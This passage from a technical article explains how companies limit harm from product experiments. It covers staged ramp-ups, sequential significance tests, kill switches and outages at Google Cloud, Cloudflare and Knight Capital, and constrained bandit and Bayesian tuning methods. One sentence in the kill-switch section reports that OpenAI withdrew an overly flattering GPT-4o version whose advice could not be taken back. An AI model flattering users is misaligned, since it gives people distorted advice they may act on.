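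Most LinkedIn experiments have over a hundred closely watched metrics. Clear harm to one metric, after correcting for the number of metrics, is enough to stop the ramp-up, but a change can advance once 80 percent of the metrics look safe. The other 20 percent could include an important guardrail, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that this rule limits errors. After a week at the 50 percent step, the software recommends a full release unless a metric has fallen significantly. Because this is an inferiority test, a harmful change can pass if the data are noisy.

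Xu and colleagues evaluated the rule by replaying it on 484 past experiments. It took 71 percent of them to the 50 percent step in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. It stopped the other 29 percent, nearly half of those at the 25 percent step. The rule would have advanced 58 percent of the experiments after one day at a 5 percent share, and all of these still qualified after seven days.

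The time saved is substantial, but the replay is weak evidence about safety. Every experiment in it had spent at least a week at 50 percent, so the sample left out changes that teams had stopped early. The researchers also did not establish which of the experiments stopped in the replay were harmful. Many probably weren't, since the formula also flags large gains.

Small tolerated losses can add up across experiments, as they can with guardrail margins, and LinkedIn ran over 5,000 experiments a year. A limit on each change protects users less when an optimizer produces changes to test more quickly.

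### Why daily checks cause false alarms

A ramp-up is meant to stop bad changes early, so someone has to keep checking the results. But an ordinary significance test has its stated error rate only if people use it once, at a sample size they chose in advance. Suppose the feed has no effect, and an engineer runs a test at the 5 percent level each day for ten days, with an equal number of new users each day. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent. This is lower than the 40 percent that ten independent tests would give, because each day's test reuses the earlier data.

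More frequent checks make this worse. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows that checking after every observation more than doubles the false-alarm rate by the time a test reaches 10,000 observations. If the checking continued indefinitely, a false alarm would be certain.

Checking a non-inferiority test daily and shipping the feed the first time it passes makes the team more likely to ship a feed that truly breaches the margin, because such a feed gets many chances to pass by luck.

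*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that experimenters at Microsoft often stopped tests as soon as they became significant, or extended tests that hadn't reached significance. A company can forbid both practices, but it can't ask people to ignore a failing product for two weeks. Sequential tests allow repeated checks while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at or below its stated level.

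### Group sequential tests

A group sequential test treats the 5 percent false-alarm rate as a budget and spends part of it at each check. The team first estimates how many users the experiment will have in total. It then chooses a spending function, which sets how much of the budget is available at each point. One common choice is

α(t) = 5% × t²

where t is the fraction of the planned data collected so far. With checks at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the data, the total spent rises from 0.3 percent to 1.25, 2.8 and finally 5 percent.

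The software turns these amounts into thresholds. It sets the first so that a feed with no effect would cross it only 0.3 percent of the time. Allowing for the overlap between the data at the two checks, it sets the second so that such a feed would cross it, without having crossed the first, with probability 1.25 − 0.3, or about 0.9 percent. In a one-sided test, the four thresholds are about 2.7, 2.3, 2.0 and 1.8 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for a single test at the end. The experiment therefore stops early only if there is strong evidence of harm, and the final check is almost as sensitive as a single test.

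Spotify has published conflicting accounts of how flexible this method is. Its *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains that a spending function allows any number of checks at any time, because the software can calculate a new threshold for each one. Its *Experimentation RFP*, a guide for companies buying testing software, warns that a check at an unplanned time invalidates the thresholds, which is true when the thresholds are fixed in advance.

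The method depends on the planned sample size. In Spotify's simulations, the false-alarm rate rose from 5 percent to 7 or 8 percent when more users arrived than planned. When fewer arrived, a function that saves most of the false-alarm budget for the end lost much of its power because much of that budget went unused.

### Always-valid inference

Johari and colleagues developed a method that needs no planned sample size. They call a p-value always valid if a change with no effect has at most a 5 percent chance of producing a p-value of 0.05 or less when the experimenter stops, whatever the reason for stopping.

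Their test starts with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are if the feed has a particular effect with how probable they are if it has none. The true effect is unknown, so the test averages this ratio over a range of plausible effects. If these follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ (a different quantity from LinkedIn's tolerance), and the current estimate is d with standard error s, the average is

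Λ = √(s² / (s² + τ²)) × exp(d²τ² / (2s²(s² + τ²)))

The experimenter can stop and declare an effect once Λ reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5 percent false-alarm rate. At any time, the p-value is 1 divided by the largest Λ so far, capped at 1.

This works because, if the feed has no effect, Λ behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. It starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its current value. The chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the gambler's average wealth would exceed the original dollar. The same limit applies to Λ over the whole experiment, no matter how often anyone checks it.

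This freedom requires stronger evidence. Suppose visits are down by 0.5 percent with a standard error of 0.2, and τ is 0.5 percent. An ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.01. But Λ is only 5.5, which gives a p-value of 0.18, and the estimated loss would have to reach 0.61 percent to be significant.

### What the two methods cost

The table combines figures from Johari and colleagues with those in Spotify's guide, which reviewed the vendors' documentation in May 2026.

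| Method | What the team sets in advance | Extra users needed | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential | Maximum sample size | A few percent | Confidence |
| Always-valid | Range of plausible effects | Often around 50%, sometimes two to three times as many in total | Optimizely, Statsig, Amplitude, Eppo, GrowthBook, LaunchDarkly, Confidence |

Of the other platforms in the guide, VWO uses a Bayesian sequential method and PostHog has no sequential test.

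The largest increase in running time comes from over 40,000 experiments in which Johari and colleagues compared their always-valid test with an ordinary test designed with the effect size already known. In practice, planners have to guess the effect size, and when the guess was wrong by 30 to 50 percent, the always-valid test usually finished sooner.

Spotify simulated an experiment with 500 users per group, a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and 14 checks. The group sequential test detected the effect 90 percent of the time, and the always-valid tests about 72 percent. Dividing the 5 percent significance level by 14 detected it 75 percent of the time. This setup suits Spotify, whose data arrive in daily batches and whose experiments have a predictable size. Spotify also sells Confidence, and all three developers of the always-valid test worked for or advised Optimizely, so each company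 had a commercial interest in its own method.

At the 1 percent step of a ramp-up, the team is looking for disasters that could appear within minutes. An always-valid test suits this step because it can detect a large effect despite its lower power. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production* (Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues) describes a system that stops an experiment in its first 24 hours only if a metric falls by more than 20 percent and the evidence is strong. At 50 percent, a group sequential test is a better fit because the team knows roughly how many users it will have and needs to detect small losses.

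Neither guarantee covers every metric. Percentile metrics, such as the loading time of the slowest 5 percent of pages, are common guardrails, but few platforms document sequential tests for them. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* warns that standard sequential tests can raise too many false alarms on metrics that keep growing for each user during the experiment, such as total minutes watched.

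### What a small share can't reveal

If a problem affects one user in 100,000, there is only a 33 percent chance that any of the 40,000 users at the 1 percent step will have it. If none do, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 40,000, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. At full release, that rate would affect about 300 users.

A harm can also be common within a small group of users. Dmitriev and colleagues often saw such cases, including features that failed only in one version of one browser. If 2 percent of the app's users have that version, the 1 percent step includes 800 of them, and their visits would have to fall by about 18 percent before the test was likely to detect the drop. Large sites often have this problem. At LinkedIn, 60 percent of experiments affected less than a tenth of active users. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on MSN that could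 reliably detect only changes of 7.8 percent or more in page views per user, although a change of 0.5 percent matters to such a mature business.

Other effects appear only when most people have the change. A server may handle a tenth of the requests but fail when it receives all of them, or creators may start making different videos once most viewers have the new feed. A test can even show an effect in the wrong direction. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) finds that when two learning algorithms in a test train on each other's data, the worse one can appear better.

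A ramp-up gives some warning of these effects, because the share of people with the new version changes while some people keep the same version. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) compares people who had the new version throughout with people who had the old one throughout. If outside events affect both groups equally and users don't affect one another, the gap between the groups should stay roughly constant as the share rises. A change in the gap suggests interference. Estimating the size of the effect at full release is harder. *Just Ramp-up* (2024) shows that combining data from steps with different shares reduces the bias in the estimate, but that a large bias can remain if the company never raises the share above a low limit.

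### Errors from combining steps

Carelessly combining data from different steps can reverse a result. Suppose one million new people enter the feed experiment each week, and the share who get the new feed rises from 1 percent in the first week to 50 percent in the second. A holiday raises subscriptions in the first week.

| | Old feed: users | Old feed: subscribed | New feed: users | New feed: subscribed |
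|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 990,000 | 4.0% | 10,000 | 4.2% |
| Week 2 | 500,000 | 2.0% | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| Both weeks | 1,490,000 | 3.3% | 510,000 | 2.2% |

The new feed does better in each week but looks much worse overall, because two thirds of the old feed's users came from the holiday week, compared with 2 percent of the new feed's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the holiday had fallen in the second week, combining the weeks could have hidden a real loss. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) reports that ramp-ups at Microsoft made it easy to pick the wrong winner in this way.

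Even without a holiday, changing the share of visitors who get the new version during an experiment can lead to the wrong choice. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulates two million visitors to a fantasy football site. Frequent visitors, who tend to arrive early, prefer the new version, and infrequent visitors prefer the current one. When 10 percent of visitors get the new version throughout, the experimenter correctly keeps the current version. When the share rises to 50 percent halfway through and the experimenter pools the data, the new version wins even though it is worse overall. Adding more users wouldn't help, because the two groups would still contain different mixes of frequent and infrequent visitors.

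One remedy is to estimate the effect separately for each step and average the estimates, weighting each by the number of people who entered during that step. In the subscription example, this gives the correct gain of 0.2 percentage points.

Another is to keep the two groups equal in size throughout. Optimizely's *Simpson's Paradox* explains that changing the split between versions causes the problem, but changing the total share of traffic in the experiment doesn't. The feed team could compare 1 percent of users on the new feed with 1 percent on the old, then 10 with 10 and 50 with 50. At the 1 percent step, the smaller control group would raise the smallest detectable fall in visits from 2.5 to 3.5 percent.

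A team can also judge the change using only people who entered at the final step. This works if that step covers a full week and the differences come from the day of the week. But when people keep the version they were first given, many frequent users will have entered at earlier steps, so the final comparison underrepresents them.

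## Kill switches and automatic rollback

A ramp-up limits how many people a bad change reaches, but the harm to those people also depends on how quickly the company can undo the change. A kill switch turns off a feature or system immediately, either manually or automatically, and a rollback restores the previous version.

### From a bad change to its removal

Most kill switches for product features rely on feature flags, settings that turn code on or off for chosen users without a new software release. The video app would contain both the old feed and the new one, and each time someone opened it, it would check the flag and run one of them. *How we use online controlled experiments at Booking.com to release new features* (Iskra and Vermeer, 2019) describes how Booking.com wraps almost every change in a flag, with each new feature off by default, so engineers can install code without changing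 anything for users. If a feature causes problems, the team that built it can turn it off in seconds and leave everyone else's new code in place.

Suppose the new feed fails to load for one request in five. Removing it involves six steps:

1. The app evaluates the flag, runs the new feed for some users and records which version each user got.
2. Telemetry, the stream of measurements that the app sends back, carries the errors to a monitoring system.
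3. An alarm rule compares the error rates of the two versions.
4. A person or a program decides to turn the flag off.
5. The new setting propagates to every server or phone that runs the feed.
6. The service recovers, which may include restarting crashed servers and clearing a backlog.

How a kill switch reaches running code depends on how that code gets its settings. Qiu, Teng and colleagues describe Airbnb's system in *Safeguarding Dynamic Configuration Changes at Scale*. A small program beside each service periodically fetches the current settings and keeps a local copy, so if the central system fails, the service continues with the last good settings. But a service can keep running a bad feature until the next fetch, and a server that has lost contact with the central system won't receive the order to stop. Uber's apps instead needed a live response from the experimentation system, and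 when that system failed, all of Uber's mobile apps and backend services went down too.

### How much harm a fault does before it stops

For a fault that does damage at a steady rate, the total is

harm = exposure × harm rate × (time to detect + time to stop)

Exposure is the number of requests per minute that reach the new version, and the harm rate is the share of those requests that fail because of it. Google's *Canarying Releases* uses these two quantities to show the value of a small initial release. If a faulty version fails 20 percent of its requests but receives only 5 percent of traffic, the overall error rate is 1 percent.

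Suppose the video app handles 60,000 feed requests a minute and sends 10 percent of them to the new feed, where one in five fails. That makes 1,200 failures a minute. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | Stop by hand | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reach the monitoring system | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Someone, or an alarm rule, notices | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Decision to stop | 10 minutes | None |
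| New setting reaches the servers | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total time | 32 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Failed requests | 38,400 | 9,600 |

Automation prevents three quarters of the failures. Starting at a 1 percent share and stopping by hand would do even better, with 3,840 failures.

A smaller share helps this much only when the fault is obvious. Detecting a subtle fault takes roughly the same number of requests to the new feed at either share, so the smaller share reduces only the harm done between the alarm and the stop.

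### Automatic stops at Booking.com, Airbnb and Meta

Booking.com's circuit breaker checks only for severe faults, such as error pages, during the first three minutes after a release. It tests for them about four times a second, or about 720 times in all, without correcting for the number of tests. Iskra and Vermeer accept the extra risk of false alarms because the significance threshold is very strict. If the threshold were one in a million, for example, 720 tests of one metric would raise a false alarm at most about 0.07 percent of the time.

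A severe fault crosses even that threshold almost immediately. In one experiment, 47 percent of the users who reached the new code got errors, and the circuit breaker stopped it within a second. If 1 percent of users normally see an error, the chance that at least nine of the first 20 see one is less than one in six trillion. When Iskra and Vermeer wrote, the system had wrongly stopped only one experiment, which the team restarted.

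Airbnb's Safe Deploys is slower but covers more kinds of harm. Lin and colleagues describe a program that matches events such as booking requests with the version each user had and writes the results to files every five minutes. Statistical software then recalculates the metrics using sequential tests. If a metric has fallen by more than 20 percent, with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less, a controller shuts the experiment down.

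Either condition can keep an experiment running. For a metric like visits per user, with a standard deviation twice its mean, an ordinary test would need about 1,300 users in each group before a 20 percent fall reached that level of significance, and a sequential test would need more. With a very large sample, a 10 percent fall would be clear, but it would be too small to stop the experiment. Safe Deploys therefore leaves most guardrail decisions to the ordinary analysis.

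The near-real-time results cover only the first 24 hours. Airbnb had earlier tried to keep a live database of every user's experiment assignments, but shut it down because the volume was too high. Limiting the results to one day keeps the data manageable, and by then slower and more complete calculations are available. However, near-real-time checks can't catch a fault that first appears on the third day.

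Lin and colleagues expected experimenters to resist Safe Deploys because its metrics differed slightly from the official ones, it took control away from teams, and a false alarm could force them to restart an experiment. But the manual method it supplemented often missed significant losses. Nearly a quarter of Airbnb's teams had been raising exposure in steps and checking performance metrics by hand. If 5 percent of users have a new feature and their bookings fall by 20 percent, total bookings fall by only 1 percent, which is easy to miss on a graph. A year after Airbnb turned Safe Deploys on by default, it covered over 85 percent of experiment starts, and Lin and colleagues credit it with helping to prevent dozens of incidents. Airbnb has since extended it to feature flags, website content and code releases.

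Meta applies the same idea to software deployment. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang et al., 2023) describes a tool that updates some of a service's servers, waits while health data accumulate, and continues only if it finds no problem. About 5.4 percent of deployments fail, most of them in the early phases, with little or no effect on users. Developers later reverse or patch by hand 0.92 percent of the deployments that pass the automatic checks and finish.

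### What Spotify's 42 percent counts

Companies also withdraw many changes that cause no emergency. The best-known figure is Spotify's 42 percent rollback rate, but the company's descriptions of it conflict. Rydberg first attributes the rollbacks to regressions that guardrail metrics detected, then describes the 42 percent as changes that either failed to improve their target or made something else worse. *The Real ROI of Experimentation* (Rydberg, 2026) returns to the narrower meaning, that teams decided not to ship because guardrails had detected problems.

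The broader description can't be a full definition, because with a win rate of about 12 percent, counting all the remaining experiments as rollbacks would give a rollback rate of about 88 percent.

A more plausible reading draws on Spotify's other figures. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that about 64 percent of experiments give a result clear enough to act on. Subtracting the wins leaves 52 percent, which either detected a regression or had enough data to show that the change made no meaningful difference. The 42 percent could be the regressions plus some of these neutral results, which would agree with Spotify's glossary, where the 42 percent includes experiments with no improvement in the success metric. Guardrails alone could then have stopped any share of experiments up to 42 percent.

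Teams roll back changes for similarly mixed reasons, including displaced usage, losses for one group, gains that fade, and real benefits that are too small to justify the added complexity. Spotify also tests new infrastructure, which can easily slow the app down but isn't meant to improve it. When a team restarts an experiment, usually because of a bug or a faulty setup, Spotify counts it again in its learning rate. If the rollback rate uses the same count, a single idea can contribute several rollbacks.

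### How stopping fails

On June 12, 2025, requests to many Google Cloud and Google Workspace products began to fail because of faulty code that had gone through a staged release and had its own kill switch. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report in full. Starting on May 29, Google had installed new code, region by region, to check customers' usage quotas. The staged release never tested the faulty part because it ran only on a certain kind of policy data, and no such data existed yet. On June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the system and was copied to every region within seconds, which crashed the quota-checking software worldwide.

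The code had a "red button" to turn it off, but Google had not put it behind a feature flag, which would have let engineers activate the check one region at a time, starting with Google's internal projects. Google concluded that this would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. During the outage, engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after 40.

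Pressing the kill switch didn't immediately restore service everywhere. In some large regions, restarting servers contacted the same database at once and overloaded it, and full recovery in one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some customers couldn't see what was happening because their own monitoring ran on Google Cloud.

On December 5, 2025, a kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch that updated the whole network within seconds. They had used the switch before and followed the standard procedure, but they had never used it on the type of rule that ran this tool. The software skipped the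 rule as intended, but then tried to read the rule's missing results and produced an error. Sites that accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic were affected for about 25 minutes.

Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change. Engineers reversed the change 21 minutes later, and the fix took one more minute to spread. Most of the delay therefore came between the alerts and the rollback. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) partly blames security controls that kept staff out of the tools they needed.

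Cloudflare responded by planning to release configuration changes in stages, with automatic rollback, as it already did for software. That would have contained this fault, but a kill switch released in the same stages takes longer to stop a fault that is already everywhere. Airbnb keeps a separate emergency route that can bypass its usual checks. Such a route needs regular testing on every kind of feature it might have to stop, because a mistake there reaches everyone at once. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still makes a reasonable case for kill switches, because complex systems eventually behave in unexpected ways and engineers then need as many controls as possible.

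Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had no automatic way to halt its order-routing system, and its attempted rollback made matters worse, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The firm stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg would no longer stop once it had completed enough of them. In 2012, engineers reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg.

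A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers. On August 1, orders carrying the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth. While processing 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to the market, which led to over four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers searched for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, and the reused flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. An automatic rollback of the latest change would have had the same effect. Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the orders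 without anyone having to find the cause.

### What a switch can't undo

Turning off a flag restores the old code and settings, but many of the effects of the new version remain.

| Effect of the change | After the switch | What a full repair would take |
|---|---|---|
| Code or settings | The old version runs again | Usually nothing more |
| Messages sent | People have already read them | A correction, which some people will miss |
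| Money moved | It stays where it went | Refunds or new trades, often at a loss |
| Habits formed | They may continue | Time, and perhaps a change that encourages a different habit |
| Models trained on the data | They keep what they learned | An older copy of the model, and new training without the affected data |

Knight could stop its orders, but it still owned the shares it had bought and owed those it had sold. The faulty orders also moved share prices, which changed what other investors paid or received, and Knight's switch couldn't have reversed their trades. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o chatbot model in 2025, it couldn't take back the advice the model had already given.

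The effect on trained models is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the new feed promotes shocking videos for two weeks, and the company uses the resulting viewing data to train its next ranking model. After the feed is turned off, that model still reflects what the feed encouraged people to watch. Engineers can repair it only if they kept an older copy and recorded which version of the feed produced which data. The problem is harder for systems that learn continuously from live traffic, as Cloudflare's bot detectors do.

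When an effect can't be undone, a limit that applies before each action can protect people better than a fast switch. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the SEC found that the limit was not connected to the system that sent orders. By the time Knight stopped, its positions totaled about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. An automatic cap would have stopped the orders near $2 million even if nobody had noticed a problem. The video app could similarly cap the number of notifications a new feature sends each hour, though such caps also block legitimate activity on unusually busy days.

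## Bandits and parameter tuning under constraints

A bandit shifts traffic between versions while it is still learning. Nobody pauses to compare the results and decide whether to ship, so the algorithm's rule for choosing a version has to include any limit on harm and apply it before each action.

### How a bandit moves traffic

Suppose 10 percent of the people who open the video app's subscription page subscribe, and a designer proposes a new page. Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, keeps a probability distribution for each page's conversion rate, the share of visitors who subscribe. If all rates seem equally likely at first, and s visitors then subscribe while f don't, the distribution is

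Beta(1 + s, 1 + f)

The software keeps a probability distribution for each page's subscription rate. Each distribution centers close to the observed rate and narrows as visitors accumulate. For each new visitor, the software draws one random rate from each page's distribution and shows the page with the higher draw. It then records whether the visitor subscribes and updates that page's distribution.

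Suppose each page has had 100 visitors, and 10 subscribed on the old page and 14 on the new one. The new page's draw is higher about 80 percent of the time, so about 80 percent of the next visitors see it. If each page had 1,000 visitors and the subscription rates were the same, that share would be 99.7 percent. The old page still gets an occasional visitor, so its share can rise again if its early results were bad luck.

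This produces more subscriptions during the test than an even split, but it shifts traffic too early for ordinary guardrail tests. The feed team needed two million users per group for a reliable non-inferiority test on visits. This bandit starts sending more traffic to the new page after 200 visitors, based only on subscriptions. If the new page gains subscribers by hiding the renewal price, the bandit will send it more traffic long before the refund requests arrive.

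### A floor on the running total

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to experiment but can never afford to fall more than 10 percent behind its usual revenue. They require the expected total reward (here, subscriptions) to stay above a fixed fraction of what the default option would have earned by itself:

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every t

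Here μ(s) is the conversion rate of the page that visitor s sees, μ₀ is the old page's rate, and α is the tolerated shortfall. The budget for exploration is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right.

Suppose μ₀ is 10 percent and the company tolerates a shortfall of 5 percent. Each visitor to the old page brings an expected 0.1 subscriptions and raises the required total by only 0.095, so the budget grows by 0.005. The new page might convert nobody, so showing it to one person could reduce the budget by 0.095. Offsetting that takes 0.095 / 0.005 = 19 visitors to the old page, so the 20th visitor is the first who can see the new page. Until the data rule out the worst case, at most 5 percent of visitors can see it, or 500 of the first 10,000.

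The cap loosens as evidence arrives. If λ is the lowest plausible conversion rate for the new page, the largest permitted share q satisfies (1 − q)μ₀ + qλ = (1 − α)μ₀, which gives

q = αμ₀ / (μ₀ − λ)

| Lowest plausible rate for the new page | Largest share of visitors who can see it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 8% | 25% |
| 9.5% or more | 100% |

Suppose 60 of the first 500 visitors to the new page subscribe, a rate of 12 percent. An ordinary one-sided 95 percent bound puts the true rate above 9.6 percent, high enough to remove the cap. But the algorithm checks its budget before every visitor, so it needs a wider interval that stays valid at every check, like those used in always-valid tests. If the lower bound λ is set 3.5 standard errors below the estimate, for example, it is 6.9 percent and the cap is 16 percent.

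Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, meaning the one that could plausibly be best. It then calculates the budget, assuming every new option's true rate is at its lower bound. If that budget is negative, the visitor gets the default instead.

With a probability that the company chooses in advance, such as 95 percent, the floor then holds at all times. The guarantee also limits regret, the expected reward lost by not always showing the best option. For n visitors and K new options, regret is at most on the order of

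√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀)

where L grows only slowly with n. An unconstrained bandit also pays the first term, so the second is the price of the floor, and halving the tolerated shortfall doubles it. A cruder plan would show only the old page until it had earned enough to cover any later loss. That plan multiplies the ordinary regret by a factor on the order of 1/(αμ₀), which is 200 here. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case.

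The floor applies to expected subscriptions, so the actual count can still fall below it by chance. Even if all 10,000 visitors saw the old page, there would be about a 5 percent chance of fewer than 950 subscriptions. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) sets its floor on actual rewards but avoids this difficulty by assuming that the default always gives the same known reward.

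A conservative bandit protects only the metric it maximizes, so it would not account for the refund requests. Protecting another metric requires a separate constraint. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) describes a bandit at Facebook that chose the resolution of uploaded videos. The goal was to raise quality while keeping each upload's chance of success above a fixed fraction of its chance under the existing rule.

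### A budget for each resource

Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Bandits with Knapsacks*, limit the total amount of each resource that an algorithm can use:

maximize the expected total reward, subject to cᵢ(1) + … + cᵢ(t) ≤ Bᵢ for every resource i

Here cᵢ(s) is the amount of resource i that choice s consumes, and Bᵢ is the budget for that resource. The process stops when a budget runs out. A shop with limited stock can use this method to find good prices, and an advertising system can use it to spend an advertiser's money. A company could also treat harm as a resource and allow, say, 500 refund requests a month.

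When resources are limited, a mixture of options can beat any single one. Suppose the app has 1,000 free-trial codes and 1,000 gift cards, and each code or card wins one subscriber. Either offer alone brings in 1,000 subscribers, while alternating between them brings in 2,000. Badanidiyuru and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds such mixtures by giving each resource a weight. It adjusts the weights as it uses the resources, and always picks the option that appears to give the most reward for its weighted resource use.

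With m options, a smallest budget of B and a best achievable total of OPT, the regret is at most on the order of

√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m/B)

apart from logarithmic factors. If every budget and the number of visitors become four times as large, regret as a share of the best achievable total falls by about half.

This method is riskier when the limited resource is a harm, such as refund requests. To encourage exploration, the algorithm uses the lowest plausible estimate of each option's consumption. It therefore initially treats an untested page as causing few refund requests, whereas a conservative bandit would be cautious about it. The monthly limit still holds, but the algorithm could use all of it in a day.

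### A floor on every choice

Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, apply the limit at every step:

μ(t) ≥ b, for every t, with high probability

With b at 9.5 percent, the algorithm could never try the new subscription page, because nobody can rule out in advance that its rate will be lower. Safe bandits avoid this problem by assuming that options resemble one another in a known way and by starting from an option the company knows is safe.

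Suppose the designer wants to enlarge the page's main picture in steps. Each step changes the conversion rate by the same unknown amount, and the team is sure it is at most 0.2 percentage points. Two steps are safe to try because they could lower the rate to 9.6 percent at worst, but three are not because they could lower it to 9.4 percent. If the team learns from the first two steps that each step lowers the rate by at most 0.1 points, five steps become safe.

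Khezeli and Bitar prove that their algorithm's regret over T choices grows no faster than √T × log T. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) handles limits that depend on unknown quantities. Its algorithm first chooses at random from a small set of safe options, then gradually enlarges the set. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) sets the minimum expected reward at a fraction of the baseline's.

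| Method | Limit in the subscription example | Who can see an untested page | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative bandit | Expected total at least 95% of the old page's | Up to 5% of visitors | Past savings can pay for a bad week |
| Bandit with knapsacks | At most 500 refund requests a month | Anyone, until the budget runs out | No limit on how quickly harm occurs |
| Safe bandit | Every visitor sees a page with an expected rate of at least 9.5% | Nobody, unless a model limits the possible loss | The guarantee fails if the model is wrong |

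### The price of a constraint

The video feed has far more than two versions. Its ranking formula is typically a weighted sum of several predictions about each video, such as how long someone will watch it and whether they will share it. Engineers tune the weights to raise the target metric without breaching the guardrails.

A Lagrange multiplier turns this constrained problem into an ordinary one by putting a price on each guardrail. Suppose that giving long videos an extra weight of w raises viewing time by 4w − w² percent and changes visits by −0.5w² percent. Without a guardrail, the best setting is w = 2, which raises viewing time by 4 percent and lowers visits by 2 percent. With a floor of −0.5 percent on visits, the best setting is w = 1, which raises viewing time by 3 percent. The engineers can find it by maximizing

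(4w − w²) + λ × (−0.5w² + 0.5)

where λ is the multiplier and the second bracket is the distance above the floor. At λ = 2, the maximum is at w = 1, exactly on the floor.

The multiplier also shows how much viewing time the company forgoes to protect visits. If the company tolerated slightly larger losses of visits, it would gain about 2 percent of viewing time for each additional 1 percent of visits lost. Moving the floor from −0.5 to −0.6 percent, for example, raises the achievable gain from 3 to 3.18 percent. Managers who think visits are worth more than that have reason to tighten the floor. They would have to set this exchange rate themselves under a weighted rule, but here it follows from the floor they choose.

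In practice, nobody knows the formulas for viewing time and visits, so software adjusts the price from the results:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × amount by which the metric breaches its limit)

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the metric is in breach and falls while there is room to spare. *LWGR* (2026) uses this rule to train a recommendation model, and *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) updates its price after adding each item to a list of recommendations. In tests for *Generative Optimization for Incentivized Advertising with Global Level Constraints* (2026), raising the multiplier steadily lowered both the cost of incentives and the revenue they brought in. Because the price rises only after a breach, a system can exceed its limit repeatedly before the price settles.

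### Choosing which settings to test

Learning how weights affect users requires live experiments that may each last a week or longer, according to Facebook's *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests* (2018). Testing every combination of five values for each of six weights would take 15,625 experiments. Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the most promising settings to test next.

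Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, describe the method that Facebook used for dozens of such searches. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings produce similar results, to each metric. For any untested setting, the model gives a predicted result μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger far from the tested settings. If f* is the best result so far among settings that meet the guardrails, the expected improvement from a new setting is

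EI = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f*) / σ

Expected improvement is the average gain over f*, counting any worse result as zero. Expected Bayesian loss is calculated the same way, but with shortfalls in place of gains. The acquisition rule, used to choose the next setting to test, multiplies expected improvement by the probability that the setting meets each guardrail.

Suppose the best acceptable setting so far raises viewing time by 2 percent. The model predicts a gain of 3 percent for setting A and 2.5 percent for setting B, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. But A has a 30 percent chance of meeting the floor on visits, while B has a 90 percent chance.

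| | Expected improvement | Chance of meeting the guardrail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 1.08 | 30% | 0.32 |
| Setting B | 0.70 | 90% | 0.63 |

The rule picks B.

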